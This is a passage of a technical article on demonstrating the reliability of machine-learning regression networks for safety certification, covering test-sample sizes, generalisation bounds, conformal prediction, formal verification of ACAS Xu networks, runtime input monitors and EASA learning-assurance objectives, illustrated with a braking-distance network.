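Suppose the braking engineers are 90% confident, before the test, that dangerous underestimates occur in at most 2 of 100,000 emergency stops. They then need about 4,200 stops without such an error, instead of 15,000, to reduce to 5% their doubt that the rate meets the required 2 in 10,000. If the requirement is one in a billion, and they are again 90% confident that the rate is at least ten times lower than required, the number of tests falls from 3 billion to about 830 million. Earlier evidence this strong makes a moderate requirement much easier to demonstrate, but an extreme one still needs too many tests to be practical.

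Most of the final confidence also comes from the starting belief. If the engineers had begun with 95% confidence, they would have needed no test. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone can justify such beliefs. By their formula, if a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. To reach 90%, the car maker would need eight earlier networks that all achieved 2 in 100,000. Confirming this by the rule of three would take 150,000 emergency stops per network without a dangerous underestimate. The eight networks would also have to be comparable with the new one, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

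Zhao and colleagues hope to obtain the starting belief from the development process instead, for instance from formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network has certain properties. The method also assumes that the tests are independent, the network stays unchanged, and customers use it in the same way throughout. They list how to justify these assumptions as an open problem.

### The operational profile

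A failure rate depends on how people use a system as well as on the system itself. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines an operational profile as a quantitative description of this use. The simplest form lists everything the system does, with the probability of each operation. Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone service in which 18% of operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17% are unanswered ones and 15% are fax calls.

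Zhao and colleagues use the profile to define a classifier's generalisation error as the total probability of all inputs that it gets wrong. For the braking network, the equivalent is the total probability of all emergency stops that it underestimates by more than 10 m:

$$p=\sum_{x}O(x)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y(x)-f(x)>10\text{ m}\}$$

Here $O(x)$ is the probability that a stop in service has inputs $x$, and the term after it is 1 for a dangerous underestimate and 0 otherwise. The rule of three bounds this quantity only if the engineers draw their test stops from $O$.

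The wrong proportions can invalidate the result even when the test set includes every condition. Suppose the engineers record 15,000 emergency stops without a dangerous underestimate, 13,500 on dry roads and 1,500 on wet ones. Suppose also that 40% of customers' emergency stops are on wet roads. The test is compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 1,500 on wet roads and zero on dry ones. In service, the overall rate would then be $0.4\times3/1{,}500$, or 8 in 10,000, which is four times the tolerable rate. To meet the requirement for these customers, the engineers should make 6,000 of the 15,000 test stops on wet roads.

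The profile is itself an estimate, and partly a guess until the car is on sale. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that engineers have no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

### Bounds based on the complexity of the model

Some guarantees need no test set, because they limit how far the error on new data can exceed the training error. The engineers cannot apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the training stops, because training fitted the network to those stops. They can, however, require the inequality to hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are $K$ such networks, $n$ training stops, and a loss of 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the training error of every network is within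 $\sqrt{\ln(2K/\delta)/(2n)}$ of its expected error on new data.

A neural network has too many possible settings for this count to be useful. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved the problem in 1971 by counting only the different ways in which the networks can label the training examples. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$, which limits this number, is the size of the largest set of examples that the networks can label in every possible way. EASA, which asks applicants for quantified generalisation bounds, prints this version for a training set of $n$ examples:

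$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

With $d=100{,}000$, a million examples and 99% confidence, the first term in the numerator is about 300,000 and the second is only 4.6, so the bound is about 0.55. A network that is wrong on 2% of its training examples would be guaranteed an error rate below 57%, but random guessing between two classes has an error rate of 50%. The engineers would need about 355 million training examples to reduce the bound to 0.05. With a separate test set, Hoeffding's inequality needs only about 920 examples for the same upper margin, because it has to hold for only one network.

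The formula applies to yes-or-no answers, so regression needs a related measure of complexity. One is the pseudo-dimension, which is the VC dimension of the question "Is the prediction above this threshold?" when each example can have its own threshold. Another is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models can fit random noise. Hoang and colleagues base their early stopping rule for linear regression on it. The engineers can also use the formula by asking a yes-or-no question about the regression error, such as whether it exceeds 10 m. But with a dimension of 100,000, the formula would then require about 50 trillion stops to bring the gap down to 2 in 10,000.

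Newer bounds are tighter, but mostly not tight enough for a safety case. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using such bounds to calculate hazard rates. They report that traditional bounds fail for deep networks, which often generalise far better than the bounds suggest. One newer method compresses the network into a simpler one and calculates the bound from that. The resulting bounds were still orders of magnitude above the measured errors, although they ranked the networks in roughly the right order. PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on how far training moves the weights from a starting distribution, have given error limits well below 100% for some image classifiers.

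EASA's Issue 02 concludes that complexity bounds for large models are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data, though it expects that tighter bounds may become usable. In the meantime, it points to bounds from a test set, but these require a large test set in addition to the training data. Complexity bounds would be most useful where data are too scarce for a test set, as with 50 fatigue specimens, but they are also weakest with so few examples.

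### Prediction intervals

A driver-assistance system might make better use of a range than of a single distance. Conformal prediction turns any network's estimates into intervals with a guaranteed coverage, which is the share of new stops whose true distance lies inside the interval. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train the network and fix it.
2. Run it on $n$ further stops, the calibration set, and sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest.
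3. Choose a target coverage $c$, such as 90%, and calculate $k=(n+1)c$, rounded up to a whole number. Let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest error.
4. For each new stop, report the interval from $\hat y-q$ to $\hat y+q$.

With 1,000 calibration stops and a target of 90%, $k$ is 901. If the errors follow a bell curve with an MAE of 2.1 m, $q$ will be about 4.3 m, so an estimate of 31 m becomes an interval from 26.7 to 35.3 m. If only underestimates are dangerous, the engineers can sort the signed errors $y-\hat y$ instead and report only an upper limit.

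If the new stop comes from the same distribution as the calibration stops, its error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the $k$ smallest is therefore $k/(n+1)$, which is between 90% and 90% + $1/(n+1)$. This guarantee holds for a distribution of any shape, including one with heavy tails.

This coverage is an average over all stops. The network's MAE is 1.8 m on dry roads but 4.8 m on wet ones, which make up 10% of stops. If the errors in each group are bell-shaped, an interval of plus or minus 4.3 m covers 90% of all stops, but only 52% of those on wet roads. The engineers can correct this by calibrating each group separately. The interval for wet roads then grows to about plus or minus 9.9 m, but it is estimated from only 100 of the 1,000 calibration stops.

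Small calibration sets cause a second problem, because the coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, show that the coverage $C$ obtained from one particular set varies according to a beta distribution:

$$C\sim\text{Beta}(k,\;n-k+1)$$

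With 100 calibration points and a target of 90%, around 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and around 10% give coverage below 86%. With 1,000 points, coverage usually stays within two percentage points of the target. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues consider aircraft design, where engineers may want separate intervals for each region of an aircraft but have little data for some regions.

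To address this, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend that engineers choose a minimum coverage and the confidence with which a single calibration set must achieve it. The engineers then raise $k$ until the beta distribution meets both conditions. For at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, 100 calibration points require the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. On wet roads, this would typically widen the interval from ±9.9 m to ±11.8 m. If an interval becomes too wide to be useful, the researchers suggest accepting a lower minimum coverage or a lower confidence.

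For rare failures, conformal prediction needs as much data as the rule of three. To get an error bound that is exceeded in only 2 stops in 10,000 on average, the engineers need at least 4,999 calibration stops, and with that minimum they have to use the largest calibration error as the bound. The average is taken over possible calibration sets, and there is a 37% chance that the bound from their particular set is exceeded in more than 2 stops in 10,000. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 15,000 stops.

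Conformal prediction also fails when conditions change. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that in real applications the assumption of a common distribution "will not hold as well as we would hope", and recommend checking coverage on separate test data. This check can detect a shift only if the test data include it. If 5% of customers' stops are on ice and the intervals miss all of them, overall coverage falls from 90% to 85.5%, while a test on dry and wet roads still gives 90%. On the icy morning, the network would predict a braking distance of 27 m, plus or minus 4.3 m, for a stop that takes 136 m.

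## Checks that do not rely on sampled averages

Errors on a test set give little information about the inputs between the sampled ones. Engineers can also prove that a network's outputs stay within limits for every input in a region, compare the network with a complete table of correct answers, or monitor it in service and ignore its output when an input looks unsuitable.

### Proving a property for every input

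Formal verification treats a trained network as a fixed formula and proves statements about it. For a network $f$, a set $\mathcal{X}$ of permitted inputs and a required property $\psi$ of the output, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) writes the statement to be proved as

$$\forall x\in\mathcal{X}:\ \psi(f(x))$$

A program called a solver searches a region of permitted inputs for a counterexample, which is an input whose output violates a given property. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

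Solvers work best on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose a tiny braking network for dry roads takes only the speed $v$, between 10 and 20 m/s, and computes

$$\hat{y}=3.5+2.4\max(0,\,v-10)+0.7\max(0,\,15-v)$$

The engineers want to prove that the estimate is never below 6 m. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 5, which only guarantees an estimate between 3.5 and 31 m. The estimate could be 3.5 m only if both ReLUs were zero, and no speed makes them both zero. The solver therefore splits the problem at 15 m/s. Below that speed the formula becomes $1.7v-10$, which is at least 7 m, and above it $2.4v-20.5$, which is at least 15.5 m, so the property holds. If the engineers had required at least 8 m, the solver would have returned a counterexample, such as a speed of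 10 m/s.

Every ReLU that can be either zero or positive doubles the number of possible cases, so 300 of them could produce $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that avoids most of this splitting into cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input. The solver repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the range of other values in the network. After splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs, the solver could often settle the rest without further splits. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

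### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had a table of scores for each piece of advice in each situation, but it took up more than 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They therefore trained 45 networks, totalling under 3 MB, to reproduce the scores. Each network is a regression model that predicts the five scores from the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The system then chooses the advice with the lowest score.

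Developers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties instead, including these:

| Situation | Required property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
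| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for all 42 networks checked |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample in the one network checked |

The limit on the score holds for every input in the region, which is the kind of guarantee a regression model needs. The counterexamples need interpretation. In the "weak left" case, the network's output differed from the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain it. For the 35 networks, they later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property was too strict.

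Two aircraft can still collide even if each piece of advice is correct when given. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) combined bounds on the networks' outputs with a calculation of every position the aircraft could reach. They proved that simplified systems were safe over whole encounters, provided the aircraft's movements stayed within assumed limits. When they relaxed the limits on movement, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

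### What solvers can do now

Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove the score limit for 41 networks, or 2.7 hours each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Researchers built one of the three, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant.

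The competition also included regression networks from Collins Aerospace, which predict the remaining useful life of aircraft components from 400 to 800 sensor values. Some problems concerned robustness, meaning that small changes in a few inputs should barely change the prediction. Others concerned monotonicity, meaning that a shift in an input should move the prediction in the expected direction. Others required the prediction to stay within a certain range when the inputs were within given ranges. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to 17.

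Larger networks are still difficult to verify. On a set of image classifiers chosen for their difficulty, the best tool solved 38 of 60 problems. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The overall winner gave one such answer. Rounding is another difficulty, because a solver may calculate with exact numbers while the network runs with rounded ones. An input close to a limit can violate it on one computer and satisfy it on another. One long-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is for solvers to produce proofs that another program can check.

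### Why the property must come first

A solver cannot check whether the braking network is accurate, because the measured distance is not part of the network. The engineers have to express accuracy as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. By the formula $d=v^2/(2\mu g)$, a car travelling at 19 to 20 m/s on a dry road with a friction value of at least 0.7 needs at most 29.2 m to stop. If the solver proves that the estimate is at least 19.2 m for every input in that range, the network cannot underestimate the stopping distance there by more than 10 m.

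The proof also covers the inputs from the icy morning. The 27 m estimate satisfies the property but is far too short, because the engineers assumed a friction value of at least 0.7, which was wrong for that road.

### Comparing every entry with a reference table

When a complete table of correct answers exists, engineers can compare the network with every entry. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center use this in Safety Nets, which combine a network with a list of its mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built them for simplified horizontal and vertical versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance systems, in four steps:

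1. Train the networks on the whole table.
2. Run them on every grid point, which is a combination of inputs listed in the table.
3. Store the correct advice for each grid point where a network is wrong.
4. In service, round the inputs to the nearest grid point. If that point is on the list, use the stored advice, and otherwise use the network's.

Christensen and colleagues had no need for a validation curve, because their networks only have to memorise a finite table and will never receive an input outside it. They therefore held back no data. They stopped training after 1,000 epochs without an improvement, but only to save computing time.

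| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

With the corrections, the advice agrees with the table at every grid point. A less accurate network would need more corrections, but the corrected advice would still agree with the table at all of those points.

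The saving in memory is less certain. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table of at least 4 GiB, but that table is for a much fuller version of ACAS X. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2.1 MiB for the simplified horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than either Safety Net. They estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB. The full systems would also be much harder to compress. The simplified horizontal version fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. At similar grid spacing, each part of the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion points instead of 53,792.

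The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. The horizontal grid has points at distances of 40,000 and 48,000 feet with none in between, so the system treats an aircraft 43,000 feet away as if it were 40,000 feet away. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring scores instead. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net that used solvers to check the network throughout 304,000 boxes between grid points, but only for one pair of fixed speeds.

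Earlier networks predicted a score for every piece of advice, but the new ones classify each situation by the best advice, so they no longer perform regression. In small networks, this change reduced the typical share of grid points needing correction at least tenfold. It works because the system only needs the best advice. A braking system needs the distance itself, so its engineers would have to choose a tolerance and store a correction wherever the error exceeded it.

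They would also have to allow for rounding. Suppose they have a complete table for dry roads at speeds up to 20 m/s, in steps of 1 m/s, and correct every error above 4 m. Rounding changes the speed by at most 0.5 m/s. At 20 m/s and a friction value of 0.75, each 1 m/s of speed changes the true distance by $v/(\mu g)$, or 2.7 m. Rounding adds at most about 1.4 m, so the total error stays below 5.4 m.

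In practice the braking engineers have no such table, only 10,000 measured stops. A network that imitates a simulation is a better candidate for this check, because engineers can run the simulation at every grid point. They would still need to check the simulation itself, since a network that perfectly matches a wrong table gives wrong answers.

### Monitoring inputs and uncertainty

A monitor checks each input or prediction in service and raises an alarm if the network may be unreliable. The simplest one checks whether every input lies within its permitted range. It can miss unusual combinations. Suppose speed and brake pressure normally rise together, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. If they lie $a$ and $b$ standard deviations from their averages, the Mahalanobis distance $D$ measures how unusual the combination is:

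$$D^2=\frac{a^2-2\rho ab+b^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

When both inputs are two standard deviations above average, $D$ is 2.1. When speed is two above and pressure two below, $D$ is 8.9, although each value on its own is no more unusual than before. An alarm threshold of 4 would flag this stop.

Other monitors estimate the uncertainty of the prediction, for example by running several networks and raising an alarm when they disagree. For a fast stop on a wet road, the network that added the effects of speed and wetness predicted 31.7 m and the one that multiplied them predicted 45.4 m, a difference large enough to trigger an alarm. The simple conformal intervals described earlier would not help here, because they have the same width for every stop.

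None of these monitors can detect the icy morning from the network's four inputs alone, because anything they calculate from those inputs would be the same on a dry road. The engineers would have to give a monitor new information, such as road temperature or wheel slip.

### A monitor built from internal features

A network's internal values can help to find signs of trouble that are present in its input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a regression network that locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image. Landing software can use the corners to calculate the aircraft's position. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres. The network's mean error was 1.6 pixels on training images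 and 4.4 on test images. The median test error was 1.9 pixels, so a minority of difficult images raised the mean.

The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns in these numbers, so that combining at most eight of them closely reproduces a patch's description. Their images came from a flight simulator and three sources of satellite or aerial views. They labelled a pattern "content" if it appeared about equally often in all four sources, and "style" if it was concentrated in some of them. Content patterns tended to respond to runway edges and markings, and style patterns to textures and rendering.

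By one measure, the network based 82% of its prediction on content patterns. This does not show that its predictions are accurate. A version trained from scratch reached 80% but had a mean test error of 7.4 pixels.

The monitor checks which patterns are active in a summary of the image, weighted towards the patches that most influence the prediction. With $a_j$ equal to 1 if pattern $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, it calculates the probability that the image contains what the network needs:

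$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j\beta_j a_j)}},\qquad b\le0,\quad \beta_j\ge0$$

Because $b$ cannot be positive and the weights $\beta_j$ cannot be negative, the monitor classifies an image as untrustworthy unless enough useful patterns are active. With invented values of $b=-3$ and three patterns weighted 2, 1.5 and 1, the probability is 5% if none is active and 82% if all are. A penalty on the total weight removes most patterns from the formula. In one setting, 34 remained, and 78% of them were content patterns.

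Valentin and colleagues tested the monitor on ordinary test images and on crops from which they had removed all four runway corners. Its AUROC was 0.96. AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives a higher probability to a random image with a runway than to a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5.

This is a promising result on an easy task. A missing runway is a much more obvious problem than haze or a partly hidden runway, and the study did not test whether the alarm predicts large errors in the corner positions. The researchers also found the 512 patterns using test images, so the monitor already used information from those images. They acknowledge that their four image sources may share features, such as clear skies, which the method would wrongly label as content.

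### Monitors make mistakes too

A monitor can miss an unsuitable input or raise a false alarm, and its threshold determines the balance between the two. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so engineers cannot read either error rate from it. If the monitor's scores followed bell curves of equal width for good and bad images, an AUROC of 0.96 would mean detecting 80% of bad images with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce detection to 56%. Valentin and colleagues do not report a threshold or a false-alarm rate.

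A monitor's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones when unsuitable inputs are rare. Suppose one braking stop in 1,000 is unsuitable, and a monitor detects 95% of these but also raises false alarms on 1% of the suitable stops. In 100,000 stops, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and misses five unsuitable stops. The car also needs a safe response to each alarm. If it allows 136 m for ice every time, it will often brake much too early on dry roads.

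The miss rate belongs in the safety calculation. The tolerable rate of dangerous underestimates is 2 in 10,000 emergency stops. If 5% of these stops are on ice, and the network dangerously underestimates all of them, the monitor may miss at most

$$\frac{0.0002}{0.05}=0.4\%$$

of icy stops, even if the network makes no dangerous error anywhere else. By the rule of three, the engineers need 750 icy test stops without a miss to show this with 95% confidence. A monitor for unfamiliar conditions therefore needs examples of those conditions, and engineers who can collect them could also use some to train the network. For conditions that nobody has thought of, they can only test the monitor on other conditions that they withheld while building it.

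### What engineers must know beforehand

| Check | Knowledge needed | Position of the braking engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The network's weights, a region of inputs and an exact property | The friction formula supplies properties for dry and wet roads |
| Exhaustive comparison | The correct answer at every grid point | 10,000 measured stops do not form a complete table |
| Monitoring | What suitable inputs look like, examples of unsuitable ones and a safe response to an alarm | They have no icy stops, and their sensors cannot distinguish ice from a dry road |

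Access to the network can also limit which checks are possible. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that solver-based verification requires full access to a network's structure and weights. A car maker that buys a braking network from a supplier may receive only a program that turns inputs into estimates. The car maker could still compare those estimates with a reference table or monitor the inputs, but it would need the supplier's help to verify the network with a solver or monitor its internal features.

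## What certification guidance asks for besides the curve

A regulator has to decide which of these checks engineers must carry out before a trained network goes into service. The most detailed guidance is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It is not law, but EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, which applicants can work with until formal rules exist.

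Engineers can trace each piece of ordinary code to a requirement but cannot do this with a network's weights, so EASA concentrates on the data and the training, an approach it calls learning assurance. In an early paper on the subject, quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA wrote that the main challenge was to guarantee that training on samples can "generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data".

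*CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and the aviation machine-learning company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped development process. Aviation engineers traditionally follow a V, working down from requirements to a design and back up through tests. The W adds a second V for preparing the data, training the network and checking what it has learned.

Most of EASA's objectives come with "anticipated means of compliance", which are suggestions for meeting them. Training curves appear in only one of these suggestions.

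### Before training starts

Under objective LM-02, applicants state in advance what performance they expect on the training, validation and test sets, and how the loss relates to the performance measure. The braking engineers would write down their limit of 2 dangerous underestimates in 10,000 emergency stops. They would also have to explain why they train on squared error, which penalises overestimates as heavily as underestimates. With this on record, they cannot pick whichever measure makes the network look best after seeing the results.

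EASA also asks for three separate datasets, and for safety-related applications the test set should share no data point with the other two. Overlapping windows from one engine could still fall on both sides of the split, because each window counts as a different data point. Elsewhere EASA asks for independently sampled data, which would rule out such windows, so an assessor has to check both conditions. For less critical applications, EASA may accept some shared data. If a network imitates a high-fidelity simulation, the test set may be entirely simulated.

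The datasets should be representative, with conditions in the right proportions, and complete, with data from the whole operational design domain (ODD). Engineers can check proportions with a standard statistical test. If 40% of stops in service are wet, but only 100 of the 1,000 test stops are, the chi-squared statistic is

$$\frac{(100-400)^2}{400}+\frac{(900-600)^2}{600}=375$$

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so this test set has the wrong proportions. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each. Ten steps per input would give the braking network 10,000 boxes, and 1,000 test stops would leave at least 9,000 of them empty. Some of those boxes may describe stops that never happen, and experts would have to judge which ones. Neither the check on proportions nor the box count would reveal that ice is missing.

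### Where the curve comes in

Objective LM-05 requires applicants to document the result of training. As evidence, EASA suggests training curves for the loss and the error measures, together with the network's performance on the validation set. An applicant could arguably comply with a training curve and a single number for validation performance, without plotting a validation curve. LM-05 sets no pass mark, so a curve that rises sharply after epoch 40 is as acceptable as a record as one that levels off.

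The validation error has a larger role in LM-07-SL, where applicants use it to choose a family of models. EASA notes that engineers usually select the model with the lowest validation error, but allows them to choose a simpler one that meets the performance requirements. Suppose a network with 10,000 weights has a validation MAE of 2.1 m, and one with 500 weights has 2.2 m. The engineers could choose the smaller network because it is easier to explain and may generalise better.

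LM-07-SL also calls for evidence about bias and variance. In the usual sense, variance describes how much a model's predictions change when engineers train it on different samples. If three networks trained on different stops predict 24, 30 and 36 m for the same 30 m stop, their average is correct, but their standard deviation is 4.9 m. The resampling methods that EASA recommends would reveal this spread. For the related objective LM-08, however, EASA suggests measuring both bias and variance from the selected model's errors on its training data. By that measure, a network that had memorised all 8,000 training stops would have zero bias and zero variance, even if it predicted new stops badly.

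### The independent test

Under LM-09, applicants evaluate the trained network on the test set and pass the result to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. If the network does not perform well enough, the applicants may have to change the data or the training settings and start again, possibly with a new test set.

At 200 stops a day, the braking engineers could replace 1,000 ordinary test stops in five days, but replacing 15,000 emergency stops would take 75. They can avoid some of this cost by planning for a second attempt. Suppose they agree beforehand that an independent tester will tell them only whether the network passed, and that they may submit one revised network. They then allow each attempt a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a bad network, which keeps the total at or below 5%. To rule out a rate of 2 in 10,000, they need

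$$n=\frac{-\ln 0.025}{0.0002}\approx18{,}400$$

emergency stops without a dangerous underestimate, instead of 15,000. This works only if they learn nothing else from the first attempt. Once they have looked at the failed stops and adjusted the network to suit them, they need new data.

### Generalisation bounds

Under LM-04, applicants should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, and under LM-14 they should verify them on the test set. For instance, the engineers could predict that the MAE on new stops will be at most 0.6 m higher than the training MAE, which is 1.7 m at epoch 40. If the MAE on the 1,000 test stops is 2.1 m, with a 99% margin of ±0.13 m, the gap is between 0.27 and 0.53 m, which is within the predicted limit.

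A bound of 50 m would pass the same check. Testing can show that a bound is too low, but a loose bound that passes is still not useful. This is a practical problem because, as EASA concedes, bounds for large networks are "often too large". EASA therefore also accepts bounds calculated from a test set.

### Requirements, stability and robustness

Four further objectives concern behaviour that an average error can hide:

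| Objective | What the applicant examines | Possible check of the braking network |
|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | Whether the network meets each requirement | Count dangerous underestimates in emergency stops |
| LM-11 | Whether training is stable when data, labels or starting weights change | Train ten networks with different seeds and some stops replaced |
| LM-12 | Whether the trained network is stable under small input changes | Add noise to the speed reading |
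| LM-13 | Whether the network is robust in adverse conditions | Test heavy rain, a faulty rain sensor and inputs chosen to mislead the network |

For LM-11, comparing only the ten validation errors would reveal little, since networks with almost identical errors can behave differently in new conditions. The engineers should also compare the networks' predictions on unusual stops.

A stable network should still respond to its inputs. At 20 m/s on a dry road, an extra 0.1 m/s lengthens the true braking distance by about 0.27 m. An estimate that rose by 3 m, or one that never changed, would be suspicious.

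EASA considers formal methods promising for LM-13, but says that current research limits them to local evaluations. That limit is too pessimistic for small networks, as the proofs for the ACAS Xu networks show.

### Coverage of every pair

Under LM-16, applicants confirm that they have completed the verification. The suggested evidence includes an evaluation of the network's performance that covers all pairs of ODD parameters. The braking network's four inputs form six pairs. With ten steps per input, each pair has 100 combinations, making 600 in total. Each stop covers one combination from every pair, so a suitable design can cover all 600 in 100 stops. Covering every combination of all four inputs would take 10,000.

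Pairwise coverage would have caught the earlier problem of fast stops on wet roads, but it can miss faults that occur only when three conditions combine, such as high speed, a wet road and a heavy load. 100 stops can cover at most 400 of the 4,000 three-way combinations. A single stop per combination also gives almost no information about how often large errors occur.

### From the trained network to the installed one

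The validation curve shows a network's error on the computer that trained it. To run the network in a vehicle or aircraft, engineers may convert it to another format, remove some of its weights or store its numbers with fewer digits. EASA asks them to assess how such changes affect the network's behaviour and to run the test set again on the converted network. The MAE could rise, for example, from 2.1 m at the original checkpoint to 2.4 m in the product, and the original curve would not show the increase.

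When a network is bought from a supplier, EASA lets the applicant rely on the supplier's documentation for several objectives, including the training records and the choice of model family, if the documentation is good enough. An applicant that converts the network for its own hardware must still carry out the independent test and the checks of requirements, stability and robustness itself. The applicant can thus use the supplier's validation curve, but EASA expects new evidence that the network suits its intended use.

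### What has changed since 2024

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed regulation on artificial intelligence. It contains general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

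EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent.

Christensen and colleagues compared some of the old and new objectives and report that Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 in two. Objective S-LM-06 concerns theoretical bounds for the training method, established before training, and SU-LM-14 concerns the generalisation of the finished network, measured afterwards. The objectives for requirements-based tests, stability and robustness remain under new numbers. The comparison does not include LM-05, so it does not show what role training curves have in the new issue.

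Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in European aviation and SAE International in engineering, are also writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, on the development and assurance of machine learning in aeronautical systems. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), they aimed to publish it in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. They missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

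The draft standard presented in 2025 covers only supervised networks that do not learn in service. Aviation engineers assign development assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. The draft goes no higher than level C, which corresponds to major failures, so it excludes the most critical functions. Its writers call safety in machine learning synonymous with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Engineers using the standard would therefore have to decide which errors are tolerable and show that the network stays within that limit, and a falling validation curve is not enough to show this.

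### Research for the regulators

Issue 02 leaves many details to MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning. The European Commission funded the project and EASA managed it. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement of the final report lists three topics: representative data, guarantees of generalisation, and robustness. The researchers evaluated methods on aviation examples and proposed a practical development process based on the W.

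According to EASA's summary in Issue 02, they advise assessing the completeness of data case by case, with several methods and a great deal of expert work. One method compresses the inputs into two or three dimensions and plots them. Gaps or dense clusters in the plot can indicate missing or excessive data. But in the braking example, speed and brake pressure normally rise together, so part of the plot may be empty because drivers rarely brake gently from high speed. Another method compares the training and test sets, which helps find imbalances between them but cannot reveal a condition missing from both.

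Some of this work bears directly on generalisation, since EASA regards complete and representative data as a prerequisite for deriving bounds. If the stops used to calculate a bound are unrepresentative, even a tight bound applies to the wrong population.

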